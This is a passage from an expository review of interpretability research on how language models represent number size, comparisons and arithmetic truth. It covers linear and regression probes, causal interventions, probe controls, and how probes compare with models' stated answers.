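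Whether the two sets share a direction depends on more than the number of parameters. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues tested the same comparisons on Llama-3-8B, which is newer than the LLaMA-2 models but smaller than two of them. In both sets, true and false statements separated along the stable direction of the paper's two-dimensional plane. They did not separate along the direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not", so the model evidently does not treat "smaller" as a negated "larger".

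Bürger and colleagues' probe classified 98% of "larger" and 99% of "smaller" statements correctly, although they had trained it only on facts and negated facts about topics such as cities, chemical elements and animals. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points across training runs. Few statements about those topics depend on which of two numbers is bigger, so training was unlikely to make the probe rely on f. The result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model has the truth feature, though it may well have f too.

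### Reading the size of a number

To compare two numbers, a model needs some representation of how large each one is. Researchers look for it with a regression probe, a linear probe that predicts a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained such probes on addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the numbers themselves cover too wide a range:

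log₂(x) ≈ w·h + b

In LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the linear probe's predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of the number. A small neural network did no better. The number of digits seems to matter most in the early layers. In the earliest layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, and it distinguished between them well only in later layers.

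Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used the same method on cross-notation comparisons, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" They generated 11,200 pairs, using 8,000 for training, 1,600 to choose settings and 1,600 for testing. The numbers have 2 to 9 digits, and one number in each pair is in scientific notation. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were 100% accurate.

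At the best layer of Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations had a median error of 2.3% and an R² (the share of variation in log-size that its predictions explain) above 0.998. On numbers from scientific papers, the median error was 19.06% and R² was 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, and that the model may represent their sizes along different directions for different roles. They also acknowledge that the 2.3% error was possible only because the probe was fitted to a very specific prompt format.

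### Why does a probe for one notation fail on the other?

A regression probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. Yuchi and colleagues attribute this imperfect transfer to the training data, because many sets of weights fit numbers in one notation equally well and the data don't favor those that also work in the other.

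For example, suppose one entry of the hidden state gives the number's size and another gives how many digits are on the page. In ordinary notation, whole numbers with more digits are larger, so a probe can predict size fairly well from either entry or a mixture of both. In scientific notation, 5.7 × 10^2 and 5.7 × 10^8 have the same number of digits, but the second is a million times larger. A probe that put weight on the digit count would therefore make errors. Training on both notations would penalize that weight, just as training on both "larger" and "smaller" removes f.

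We can only guess that the probe uses the digit count, but Zhu and colleagues' finding about the earliest layer makes that guess reasonable. The success of the mixed probe shows that a single weighted sum can recover the size in either notation. It does not prove that the model has one shared code for size. If the model used a separate direction for each notation, and each direction was inactive when the other was in use, a probe could still read both by adding the two directions together.

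### Why are close numbers harder to compare?

The simplest way to compare two numbers with a regression probe is to predict the size of each and see which prediction is larger. This often fails when the numbers are close. The base-2 logarithms of 570 and 580 differ by only 0.025, while a typical error of 2.3% shifts a prediction by 0.033, so an error in just one of the two predictions can reverse their order.

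Across the seven models, Yuchi and colleagues found that this method became less accurate once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. It was no better than chance when their logarithms differed by less than 0.2, meaning that one number was less than about 15% larger than the other. Mistral-7B's median error would suggest a much narrower gap. R² can be high despite large errors because numbers of 2 to 9 digits vary so much in size. An R² of 0.998 is compatible with a root-mean-square error of about 0.34 on the log scale, which is an error of 27% in the number itself. Many small errors and a few large ones would produce both this R² and the small median error. The predictions could also be too high in one notation and too low in the other, which would especially hurt the comparisons because every pair mixes the two notations.

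Yuchi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict directly whether the first number was larger, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the model had read both numbers. Accuracy ranged from 93.5% for OLMo-2-7B to 98.9% for Qwen3-8B, even though the models' stated answers were only 50% to 70% correct. The classifiers also did worse on close numbers, but they still did better than the comparison of two separate predictions, and much better in four of the seven models.

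The classifiers' overall accuracy is too high for them to have been guessing on all the close pairs. If both numbers in a pair have the same length and all values are equally likely, about 16% of pairs differ by less than 15%. A classifier that guessed on these pairs and got the rest right would be 92% accurate, slightly below the weakest of the seven. Even if all of the Qwen3-8B classifier's errors were on close pairs, it would still be right on about 93% of those pairs.

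A third probe predicted the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers from the same final hidden state. In every model, it compared numbers more accurately than the two separate predictions did. It performed about as well as the classifier in three models and worse in the four where the classifier was strongest. Yuchi and colleagues presume that these four models compare the numbers internally, though a linear probe can itself subtract one stored size from another.

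*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes a similar pattern in people, who take longer to compare two numbers when the ratio between them is closer to one. Psychologists explain this with a mental number line that is compressed logarithmically. On a log scale, 52 and 57 are as far apart as 520 and 570, so the same amount of noise makes both pairs equally hard to compare. The probes fit this account in one respect, since their accuracy did not fall for numbers that were larger or had more digits.

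However, models' stated answers do not always follow the ratio. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy rose from 75.2% when one number was 1.05 times the other to 89.2% when it was three times as large. A Mistral model's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. Both models were at chance when comparing durations or distances, although their hidden states had an equally clear logarithmic structure for these quantities, so this structure is evidently not enough for a correct comparison.

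Yuchi and colleagues' test is also fairly narrow. It uses only positive exponents and one question template. The classifier's label is whether the first number is larger, which corresponds to f in the earlier example, not t. Each prompt is a question, so it contains no statement for the classifier to label as true or false.

### How does a model bring two numbers together?

A probe can find a number in places where the model doesn't use it. Zhu and colleagues could read both numbers in an addition question from later tokens. But replacing the hidden states at tokens outside the numbers hardly changed the model's answer, except at the last token of the question.

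*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) intervened on models' hidden states for comparison questions, such as whether one person was born before another. It found a direction that tracked birth years in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and shifted the second person's hidden state along it. This reversed the yes-or-no answer more often than a shift in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. Shifting along the direction for death years also worked, while shifting along the one for latitudes did little better than a random shift. Llama-3-8B was only 56% accurate on latitude questions, so it may have been doing little comparison that a shift could influence.

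The most detailed account of what happens next is from September 2026. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. They traced the comparison through three of its 28 layers:

1. By layer 13, the hidden state at each number contains that number's size along a single direction. The hidden states of different numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison depends mainly on their positions along this straight direction.
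2. In layer 14, one attention head (number 14) copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. It does this whatever the first number is. The model adds the copy to the second number's hidden state along a different direction, nearly at right angles to the one that holds the second number's size. The two sizes then act as coordinates on a plane, and a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.
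3. Six neurons in layer 14 and six in layer 15 then turn these coordinates into a result. The neurons belong to the part of each layer that processes one token's vector at a time. Those in layer 14 respond to limited ranges, for example when the two numbers are close together, and some compare the numbers only within such a range. Those in layer 15 combine these partial results and respond to which number is larger across the whole range. Together with other neurons, they write the result along a single direction.

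To test these steps, Hindupur and colleagues took one component of the hidden state from a prompt such as "99 and 61" and inserted it into a prompt that differed in one number, such as "12 and 61". If the model uses that component to decide which number is larger, it should now answer with the first number, 12, rather than 99, because the intervention changes which position the model picks but not the numbers in the prompt. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer across 400 test cases.

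| What the researchers replaced | When the first number differed | When the second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first number, at its own position in layer 13 | 94.0% | not tested |
| Size of the first number, in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
| Size of the second number, in layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| Both sizes on the shared plane in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Result of the comparison, in layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

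The zeros are also informative, because inserting the size of a number that is the same in both prompts should change nothing. The figure for head 14 was 46.0%, but it rose to 71.0% when Hindupur and colleagues replaced the same component in the summed output of all the heads in the layer, so other heads probably carry some of the information.

Replacing a single direction also worked better than replacing the whole hidden state. At the second number in layer 13, replacing the whole state gave the predicted number in only 11.5% of cases. The model often combined digits from the two prompts instead. For example, it answered 59 when the second number was 89 in one prompt and 52 in the other. Evidently, the whole hidden state also carries information about the digits, while replacing the single direction changes the comparison without disturbing them.

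To test the twelve neurons, the researchers replaced both sizes on the plane but held the neurons at their original values. The replacement then changed the answer much less often, so much of its effect must pass through these neurons.

The model extends the method to three numbers. At the second and third numbers, it records whether the current number is the largest so far. An attention head in layer 20 later combines these results to get the position of the largest number.

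This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers could predict how the answer would change. However, they found most of the directions by searching for ones that changed the answer, and such a search can exploit shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use. With 16 training examples, one direction worked in every training case but in only 69% of new ones, so they used 128 examples. They also don't claim that the model needs these components, since it might reach the same answer another way without them.

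The test pairs were also easy. The two numbers always differed by more than 10, began with different digits, and were written in ordinary notation, so the experiments do not show how a model compares 5.7 × 10^2 with 580. The direction in layer 15 encodes which number is larger, not whether a statement is true. To judge "Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one", a model would still have to combine the result of the comparison with the word "smaller", and Hindupur and colleagues did not trace this step.

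## Could the probe be doing the mathematics itself?

A probe can score well on mathematical statements even if the model never computed whether they are true. The text "37 + 15 = 52." contains everything needed to check the equation, so a probe that can add could work out the answer from a hidden state that preserves the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from such a hidden state. Its accuracy would then depend on what the probe had learned rather than on what the model had computed.

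A linear probe is much less flexible, because it can only add up weighted numbers. That is enough to compare two numbers, but not to check an equation.

### Why a probe can compare numbers but not check sums

The argument for this uses only simple algebra and is not taken from any of the studies. Suppose a hidden state stores the size of x along one direction and the size of y along another, and the model has done nothing further with them. A probe that subtracts the second from the first outputs x − y, which is positive exactly when x is larger. The same method works if the state stores logarithms, since the larger number has the larger logarithm. A probe for "x is larger than y" can therefore be perfect even if the model never compared the two.

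For an equation a + b = c, the corresponding output is the error, d = c − (a + b). A true equation has d = 0, while the false equations of Poulis and colleagues have errors of 1 to 10 in either direction.

| Equation | d | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 + 15 = 45. | −7 | No |
| 37 + 15 = 52. | 0 | Yes |
| 37 + 15 = 59. | 7 | No |

The true equations are in the middle, but a probe can only rank statements from one end to the other. If errors in both directions are equally common, a true equation scores above half of the false ones and below the other half, so the AUROC is 0.5. The best threshold, just to one side of zero, classifies all the true equations and half of the false ones correctly, so accuracy is 75% when half the equations are true. Changing the weights on a, b and c does not raise this limit, because for any given a and b the score still rises or falls steadily with c, and the true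 result stays between the false ones.

The hidden state may hold more than sizes, such as last digits or a separate code for each number. It may even hold the finished sum. But as long as the model has not combined the left side of the equation with the stated result, the probe's score is one amount for the left side plus another for the result. Consider four equations:

- 37 + 15 = 52 and 37 + 18 = 55, which are true
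- 37 + 15 = 55 and 37 + 18 = 52, which are false

The true pair of equations and the false pair contain the same two left sides and the same two results, so their scores have the same total. The probe therefore can't rank both true equations above both false ones, so no threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. To get all four right, the probe needs a feature in the hidden state that depends jointly on both sides of the equation, and only the model can have computed that feature.

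Success on equations is therefore stronger evidence that the model does the computation than success on comparisons. Probes for one-operation equations succeed easily in the later layers. Comparisons become equally demanding when "larger" and "smaller" statements are mixed, because the same two numbers in the same order then make one kind of statement true and the other false.

The assumption that the stated result alone carries no information about whether a statement is true isn't quite correct for products. If both numbers are drawn from 1 to 99, about 74.5% of true products are even. Ten of the twenty possible errors are odd, so only half of the false products are even. A classifier that checked only whether the result was even would therefore get about 62% of the multiplications right. This effect is too small to explain the results in later layers, but it could contribute to weak results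 in earlier ones.

The joint signal could also be a by-product of other processing. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, put "Alice:" before half of a set of statements about cities and "Bob:" before the rest. Some of the statements contained "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, starting with "Alice" or containing "not". This combination, called an exclusive or (XOR), poses the same problem as the four equations and has no obvious use to the model. A reader who tried a similar test on another model got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR, and a probe can reach 75% without any joint signal.

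A successful equation probe shows that the network has combined the two sides of the equation in some way, but not that the network uses the combination to judge whether the equation is true.

### How well would a shortcut do?

The model may also have combined only parts of the numbers. The table lists the accuracy of several partial checks, assuming that half the statements are true.

| Partial check | Calculation | Accuracy |
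|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a sum or product | (100% of true + 90% of false) / 2 | 95% |
| Whether a sum or product should be odd or even | (100% of true + 50% of false) / 2 | 75% |
| Tens words in a comparison | (1,620 + 180) / 1,980 | 90.9% |
| First number in a comparison | 1,496 / 1,980 | 75.6% |

The last-digit check misses only two of the twenty possible errors, −10 and +10. Its AUROC is also 0.95, since a true equation scores higher than 90% of the false ones and ties with the rest. An AUROC of 0.95 on sums could therefore come from a model that computes the whole sum or from one that computes only its last digit. Either way, the model has done some of the mathematics, because a linear probe can't check whether two last digits match.

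A linear probe can, however, carry out the comparison shortcuts itself. The comparisons in *The Geometry of Truth* use 45 numbers in five groups of nine, and the numbers in each group share a tens word such as "fifty". Of the 1,980 ordered pairs, 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 share a tens word. A classifier that compares only the tens words gets the other 1,620 pairs right, plus half of the 360 by guessing.

Guessing from the first number alone also works surprisingly well. Statements that begin "Ninety-nine is larger than" are always true, those that begin "Fifty-one is larger than" are always false, and those that begin "Seventy-five is larger than" are true for 22 of the 44 possible endings. In general, if n of the other numbers are smaller than the first, the best guess is right for n or 44 − n of the endings, whichever is greater. Summing this over n from 0 to 44 gives 1,496 correct answers.

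The wording-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* does even better, getting 97% to 99% of these comparisons right. A probe trained and tested on the same comparisons could also succeed from the wording alone, so high accuracy on them is very weak evidence about the model.

### What happens when the network has learned nothing?

To separate the probe's contribution from the model's, researchers can scramble the model's weights and train the probe again. If the probe still succeeds, the model's training can't be the reason.

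*Probing the Geometry of Truth* compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random and trained weights, using statements about animals. With random weights, four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 at layer 12. With the trained weights, all four had AUROCs of 1.0. So these probes couldn't produce a truth direction on their own.

Marks instead shuffled the values within each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the general statistics of the weights. Some probes did worse than guessing on the shuffled network. Marks suggests that this came from splitting a small dataset into training and test parts. If the training part contains more true statements about India than false ones, the test part must contain more false ones, so a probe that learned to associate India with truth will do badly on it.

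Marks also concluded from this experiment that XORs do not appear by chance in any large network. One commenter objected that a scrambled network lacks the general-purpose representations a trained one develops. Comparison with a scrambled network can show that random mixing is not enough to produce the signal, but not that training produced it for a purpose.

Both experiments used factual statements, and a scrambled network contains no information about whether they are true. The test would be more informative for number comparisons, because the statement itself contains everything needed to judge it. A scrambled network might still carry the identity of both numbers to the last token, and a probe could then learn a weight for each number. High accuracy on comparisons would therefore mean that the probe itself was comparing the numbers.

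### Could the probe be memorizing?

A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights, and Poulis and colleagues trained theirs on 700 equations. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Accuracy on the training equations is therefore uninformative, and accuracy on new equations may also depend on memorization if they contain the same numbers.

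Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorizing the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, using ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real labels, but it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorizing. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though their 71.2% accuracy on the arbitrary labels shows that they memorize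 a lot too.

A control task for comparisons would give each number from fifty-one to ninety-nine an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict the label of the first number in each statement. If the probe succeeded, it would be able to memorize a value for each number, which is all the comparison task requires.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A low control score may therefore mean only that the two tasks are different.

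Shuffling the real labels within groups avoids some of this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An arithmetic version could shuffle truth labels among equations with the same stated result.

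A more direct test is to hold out some numbers from the training statements and test the probe on statements that contain them. A probe that had memorized a value for each training number would have none for the held-out ones. This test matters most for comparisons, because a probe could solve them using a separate value for each number, which wouldn't work for a balanced set of equations. Even so, a probe could work out the value of "sixty-seven" if it had learned values for "sixty" and "seven" from other numbers.

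The test by Yuchi and colleagues largely includes this control by chance. They used about 1,000 training pairs for each length from 2 to 9 digits. There are 90,000 five-digit whole numbers, so if they drew the numbers evenly, only about 2% of the five-digit numbers in the test pairs would also have appeared in training. The share would be smaller for longer numbers.

### Pairs, full stops and lucky layers

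Other controls deal with features of the text that happen to differ between true and false statements. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested several of these on factual sentences and used minimal pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." These differ in one word, so subtracting one hidden state from the other removes most of what they share, including the topic. An arithmetic pair would be "37 + 15 = 52." and "37 + 15 = 55." The size of the operands could not help a probe tell these apart, though the size of the result might.

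The differing word can itself leak into the measurement. At layer 0, before the model has processed anything, a hidden state represents only its own token. The full stop is the same in every sentence, so a probe there must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and probed the last word instead, the average across six models was 0.534, and the small excess came from the word itself. Leaving out the full stop also changed a later conclusion. It reduced the average advantage of a probe that used the whole hidden state over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional.

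Poulis and colleagues checked whether the final token explains why an instruction changes the truth direction. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop barely moved the direction, but removing the word "Answer" as well brought it back close to the direction for plain statements. The cue to answer therefore explains much more of the difference between the two kinds of prompt than the punctuation does.

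Choosing the best layer after looking at the results can also make a probe seem better than it is. To measure this effect, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within each pair and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Over 200 repetitions with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45 pairs of common facts, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588. With the real labels it was 0.938, which no random run reached. The estimated chance of a score that high with random labels is therefore (1 + 0)/(200 + 1), or about 0.5%.

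Reporting only the best layer inflates AUROC by chance, though less so with more test statements. With 300 test equations and random labels, the AUROC at one layer has a standard error of about 0.033. If the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were independent, the best would reach about 0.57 on average. Neighboring layers are similar, so the true figure is probably lower. The choice of layer can't explain the strong results for one-operation equations, but an AUROC of 0.59 for three operations would be weak evidence of a real signal if it came from the best of 32 layers. Poulis and colleagues reported that figure for layer 25, which they used for all their tasks.

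### Which controls have the arithmetic studies used?

The two most detailed studies of equations and comparisons report only some of these controls.

| Control | What it tests | Poulis and colleagues (equations) | Yuchi and colleagues (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled network | Whether the probe succeeds without a trained model | Not reported | Not reported |
| Arbitrary labels | How much the probe can memorize | Not reported | Not reported |
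| Held-out operands | Whether the probe relies on numbers it has seen | Not reported | Mostly, for long numbers |
| Minimal pairs | Whether other differences in the text matter | Not reported | Not reported |
| Same token at the end | Whether the last token gives away the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Permutation test | How much the choice of layer helps | Not reported, but results given for every layer | Not reported, but layers for the size probes chosen on separate data |

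*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* trained probes on Gemma 2 2B to predict the first digit of a three-digit sum from the hidden state at the equals sign. At layer 5, small neural networks could already read each digit of the two operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the first digit of the sum at that layer too, but they did so accurately only in much deeper layers. The paper concludes that its probes probably refine partial information about the result that the model has already computed.

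This is good evidence but not proof. A probe might easily read each digit separately and still be unable to learn addition from 560 training examples. Later layers could also hold the operands in a form that makes the addition easier for the probe. The probes for one-operation equations show a similar delay.

For comparisons, the order in which information becomes readable across layers is harder to interpret. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes can read the sizes of the numbers after several layers, and which number is larger only later still. The model might be comparing the numbers in between. But the probes read the sizes at the numbers themselves and the comparison at the end of the prompt, so the model could instead be using those layers to bring both sizes to the last token, where a probe can subtract them.

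The classifier's advantage on close numbers in four of the seven models does not rule out the probe making the comparison itself either. Both the classifier and the probe for the ratio compute weighted sums of the same hidden state, but the classifier is trained only to get the order right, so it might have learned a better way to subtract. For two-digit numbers in ordinary notation, the interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show that the model makes the comparison, but no one seems to have repeated them across notations.

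The most useful missing test for equations, and one of the easiest to run, would use false sums that are all off by exactly 10. Their last digits would always be correct, so a last-digit check would do no better than guessing. A probe that still separated true sums from false ones would have to be using information about the rest of the number.

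## Do probes beat the model's own stated answers?

A probe is most useful when it reveals something researchers can't learn by asking the model. Yuchi and colleagues provide a striking example in mathematics, using comparisons between numbers written in different notations. To collect stated answers, they showed each model one solved example, a choice between 9.9 × 10^2 and 100, and then asked about a new pair in the same format. The table compares the numbers the models wrote with the output of linear classifiers trained on the models' hidden states.

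| Model | Stated answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 97.38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 95.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 94.81% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 96.44% |

The probes are 29 to 48 percentage points more accurate than the models' stated answers. Two of the models did about as well as guessing, which would get 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model whose activations are not public, stated the right number 94.19% of the time, about as often as the weaker of these probes. It is an older model that answers without reasoning first, and no one seems to have published results on these pairs for the models of late 2026.

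### One example against 8,000

The comparison between the two columns is uneven, because Yuchi and colleagues fitted each probe on 8,000 labelled pairs but gave the models only one example, and a probe fitted on one pair would be useless too.

Llama-2-7B also always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a weaker form of the same bias. (The paper is inconsistent about the original example, with the correct number first in the printed prompt but second in the error analysis.) A model that always picks one position gets about half the pairs right, whatever it has computed about the numbers, so we can't tell from Llama-2's 50.81% accuracy whether it can compare them.

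More examples helped every model, but the gains levelled off at around five. Alternating the position of the correct answer stopped Llama-2 and Mistral from favouring one position, but not DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When the two numbers differed by less than about 7%, the small models were still close to chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75% to 85% of the time. None of the five examples contained numbers that close. Unlike the probes, stated answers also became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

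Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the same 8,000 pairs, so the models' stated answers were based on training with the same labels as the probe.

| Model | Stated answers after fine-tuning | Probe's remaining lead | Stated answers after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.69% | 8.9 points | 89.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.06% | 13.3 points | 95.19% |
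| Llama-2-7B | 94.44% | 4.0 points | 94.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.44% | −1.6 points | 95.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.69% | 0.8 points | 99.31% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.75% | 5.8 points | 90.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.19% | 2.7 points | 99.00% |
| Average | 91.61% | 4.8 points | 94.83% |

Fine-tuning the models on the same labels as the probes raised the average accuracy of their stated answers from 57.33% to 91.61%, which closed about 88% of the gap to the probes' average of about 96.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fine-tuned answers were correct on 26 more of the 1,600 test pairs than the probe was. Three other models still trailed their probes by 6 to 13 points.

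### Did the models already know?

Neither probing nor fine-tuning clearly shows that the models had compared the numbers all along and only needed to learn how to report the result. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, but the probe may be making the comparison itself. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and 8,000 examples may be enough to teach it both how to compare numbers across notations and how to answer.

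The gains from five examples are more informative because adding examples to a prompt changes no weights. They suggest that the models could already make many of the easier comparisons. A learning curve for fine-tuning would help show whether they could also make the harder ones. If answers became accurate after a few dozen pairs, the training would probably be bringing out an existing ability. Slow improvement over thousands of pairs would suggest that the training was teaching the models a new one.

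The last column of the table comes from a further experiment, in which Yuchi and colleagues trained the model and the probe together. They minimized

L = L(answer) + 0.02 × L(probe)

where L(answer) is the usual loss on the text the model writes and L(probe) is the loss of a classifier attached about 90% of the way up the layers. The average rose by another 3.22 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which removes about 38% of the remaining errors. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 99%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

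Yuchi and colleagues conclude that improving the internal representation improves the answers. That is plausible, but the second loss also gives training another way to use each label, and they did not test the link by changing hidden states while the model was answering. In support of their view, they report that models with more accurate probes in the first three layers also tended to give more accurate stated answers, perhaps because information that appears in later layers comes too late for the model to use. However, they compared only seven models, and better models may just be better at both.

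### A yes-or-no answer is itself a linear probe

When the answer is a single word, the two methods turn out to be closely related. A model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its final hidden state *h*. If *u* is the weight vector for "YES" minus the one for "NO", the difference between their scores is

m = u·h

A model that must choose between "YES" and "NO" answers "YES" whenever the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit is above zero. This difference is a linear function of the model's final activations, so the stated answer is also a linear probe, with weights from the model's own training and a threshold fixed at zero. A trained probe can beat it by using a better threshold, better weights or an earlier layer. If the whole advantage comes from the threshold, the output probabilities already contained the information, and reading the activations was unnecessary.

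In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) separated these possibilities using logic problems. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and a small change made the other half invalid. The model output "YES" for all 1,200. A probe was 89.8% accurate on kinds of argument it had not been trained on.

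The model's answer margins were above zero for every conclusion, but they were usually higher for the valid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887 against the probe's 0.964. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9 was enough to make most of the answers correct, so the model does not seem to have been hiding what it knew.

| Method, on Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stated answer | 50.0% |
| Stated answer with one fitted threshold | 81.0% |
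| Stated answer after four worked examples | 81.4% |
| Probe | 89.8% |
| Stated answer after written reasoning | 90.2% |

The new threshold accounts for 31 of the probe's 40 points of advantage. It can be set without labels, since placing it at the median margin also gave 81.0% and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. The worked examples had much the same effect, moving the average margin almost exactly to zero and changing the ranking of the conclusions much less.

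Probes added little in larger models. The probe's advantage in AUROC over the model's stated answers fell to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion one, though it still got 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion model misjudged right. The 8-billion model scored 94.3% when Villuri and colleagues restricted its answers to "YES" or "NO". Without that restriction, it scored 84.8%, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion model, and 113 of its responses contained neither word. Treating those responses as evidence that the model didn't know the answer would have overstated the probe's advantage by about nine points.

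The second task is closer to arithmetic. An ant starts at (0, 0) and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model must judge whether a stated final position is right. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a wider gap than on the logic problems. With four to six moves, neither was much better than guessing. A probe may therefore have a larger advantage over the margin when a model has only partly worked out the answer, and the same could be true for equations with several operations.

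The distinction between ranking and threshold also matters when a model states a probability instead of a yes or no. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting questions, a probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. Its average calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Rescaling the stated probabilities might have produced a similar improvement.

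### How much depends on the question?

A model's stated answer can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) showed this on simple arithmetic with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and returns a probability for each. For 674 + 27 − 60, for example, the options might be 642, 639, 644 and "None". Jev picked the correct result 99% of the time when it was among the options, but picked "None" only 7% of the time when all three numbers were wrong.

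The researchers then asked Jev about each number separately. With "true" and "false" as multiple-choice options, Jev rejected all three wrong numbers in 27% of cases. Changing only the question type to Jev's built-in yes-or-no format raised that to 99%. Even in the multiple-choice format, the scores ranked correct numbers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.985. In the original task, a threshold for "None" chosen on separate problems raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, and Jev still picked the correct result 97% of the time when it was available.

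Zhong and colleagues used no probes, but their results show how the question format can exaggerate a probe's advantage over stated answers. A researcher who asked only the multiple-choice question would have measured Jev's stated accuracy at 27%, and a good probe would then have seemed to reveal a lot of hidden arithmetic knowledge. Asking yes-or-no questions elicits nearly all of that knowledge without access to the activations.

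Villuri and colleagues found a case where no threshold could correct the model's answers. They asked the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With the options in one order, its margins had an AUROC of 0.03, ranking the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The model had evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but swapped the letters. Thresholds also transferred poorly between prompts. One fitted on a different wording gave Qwen3-0.6B an accuracy of 63% to 83%, depending on how far apart the typical margins were.

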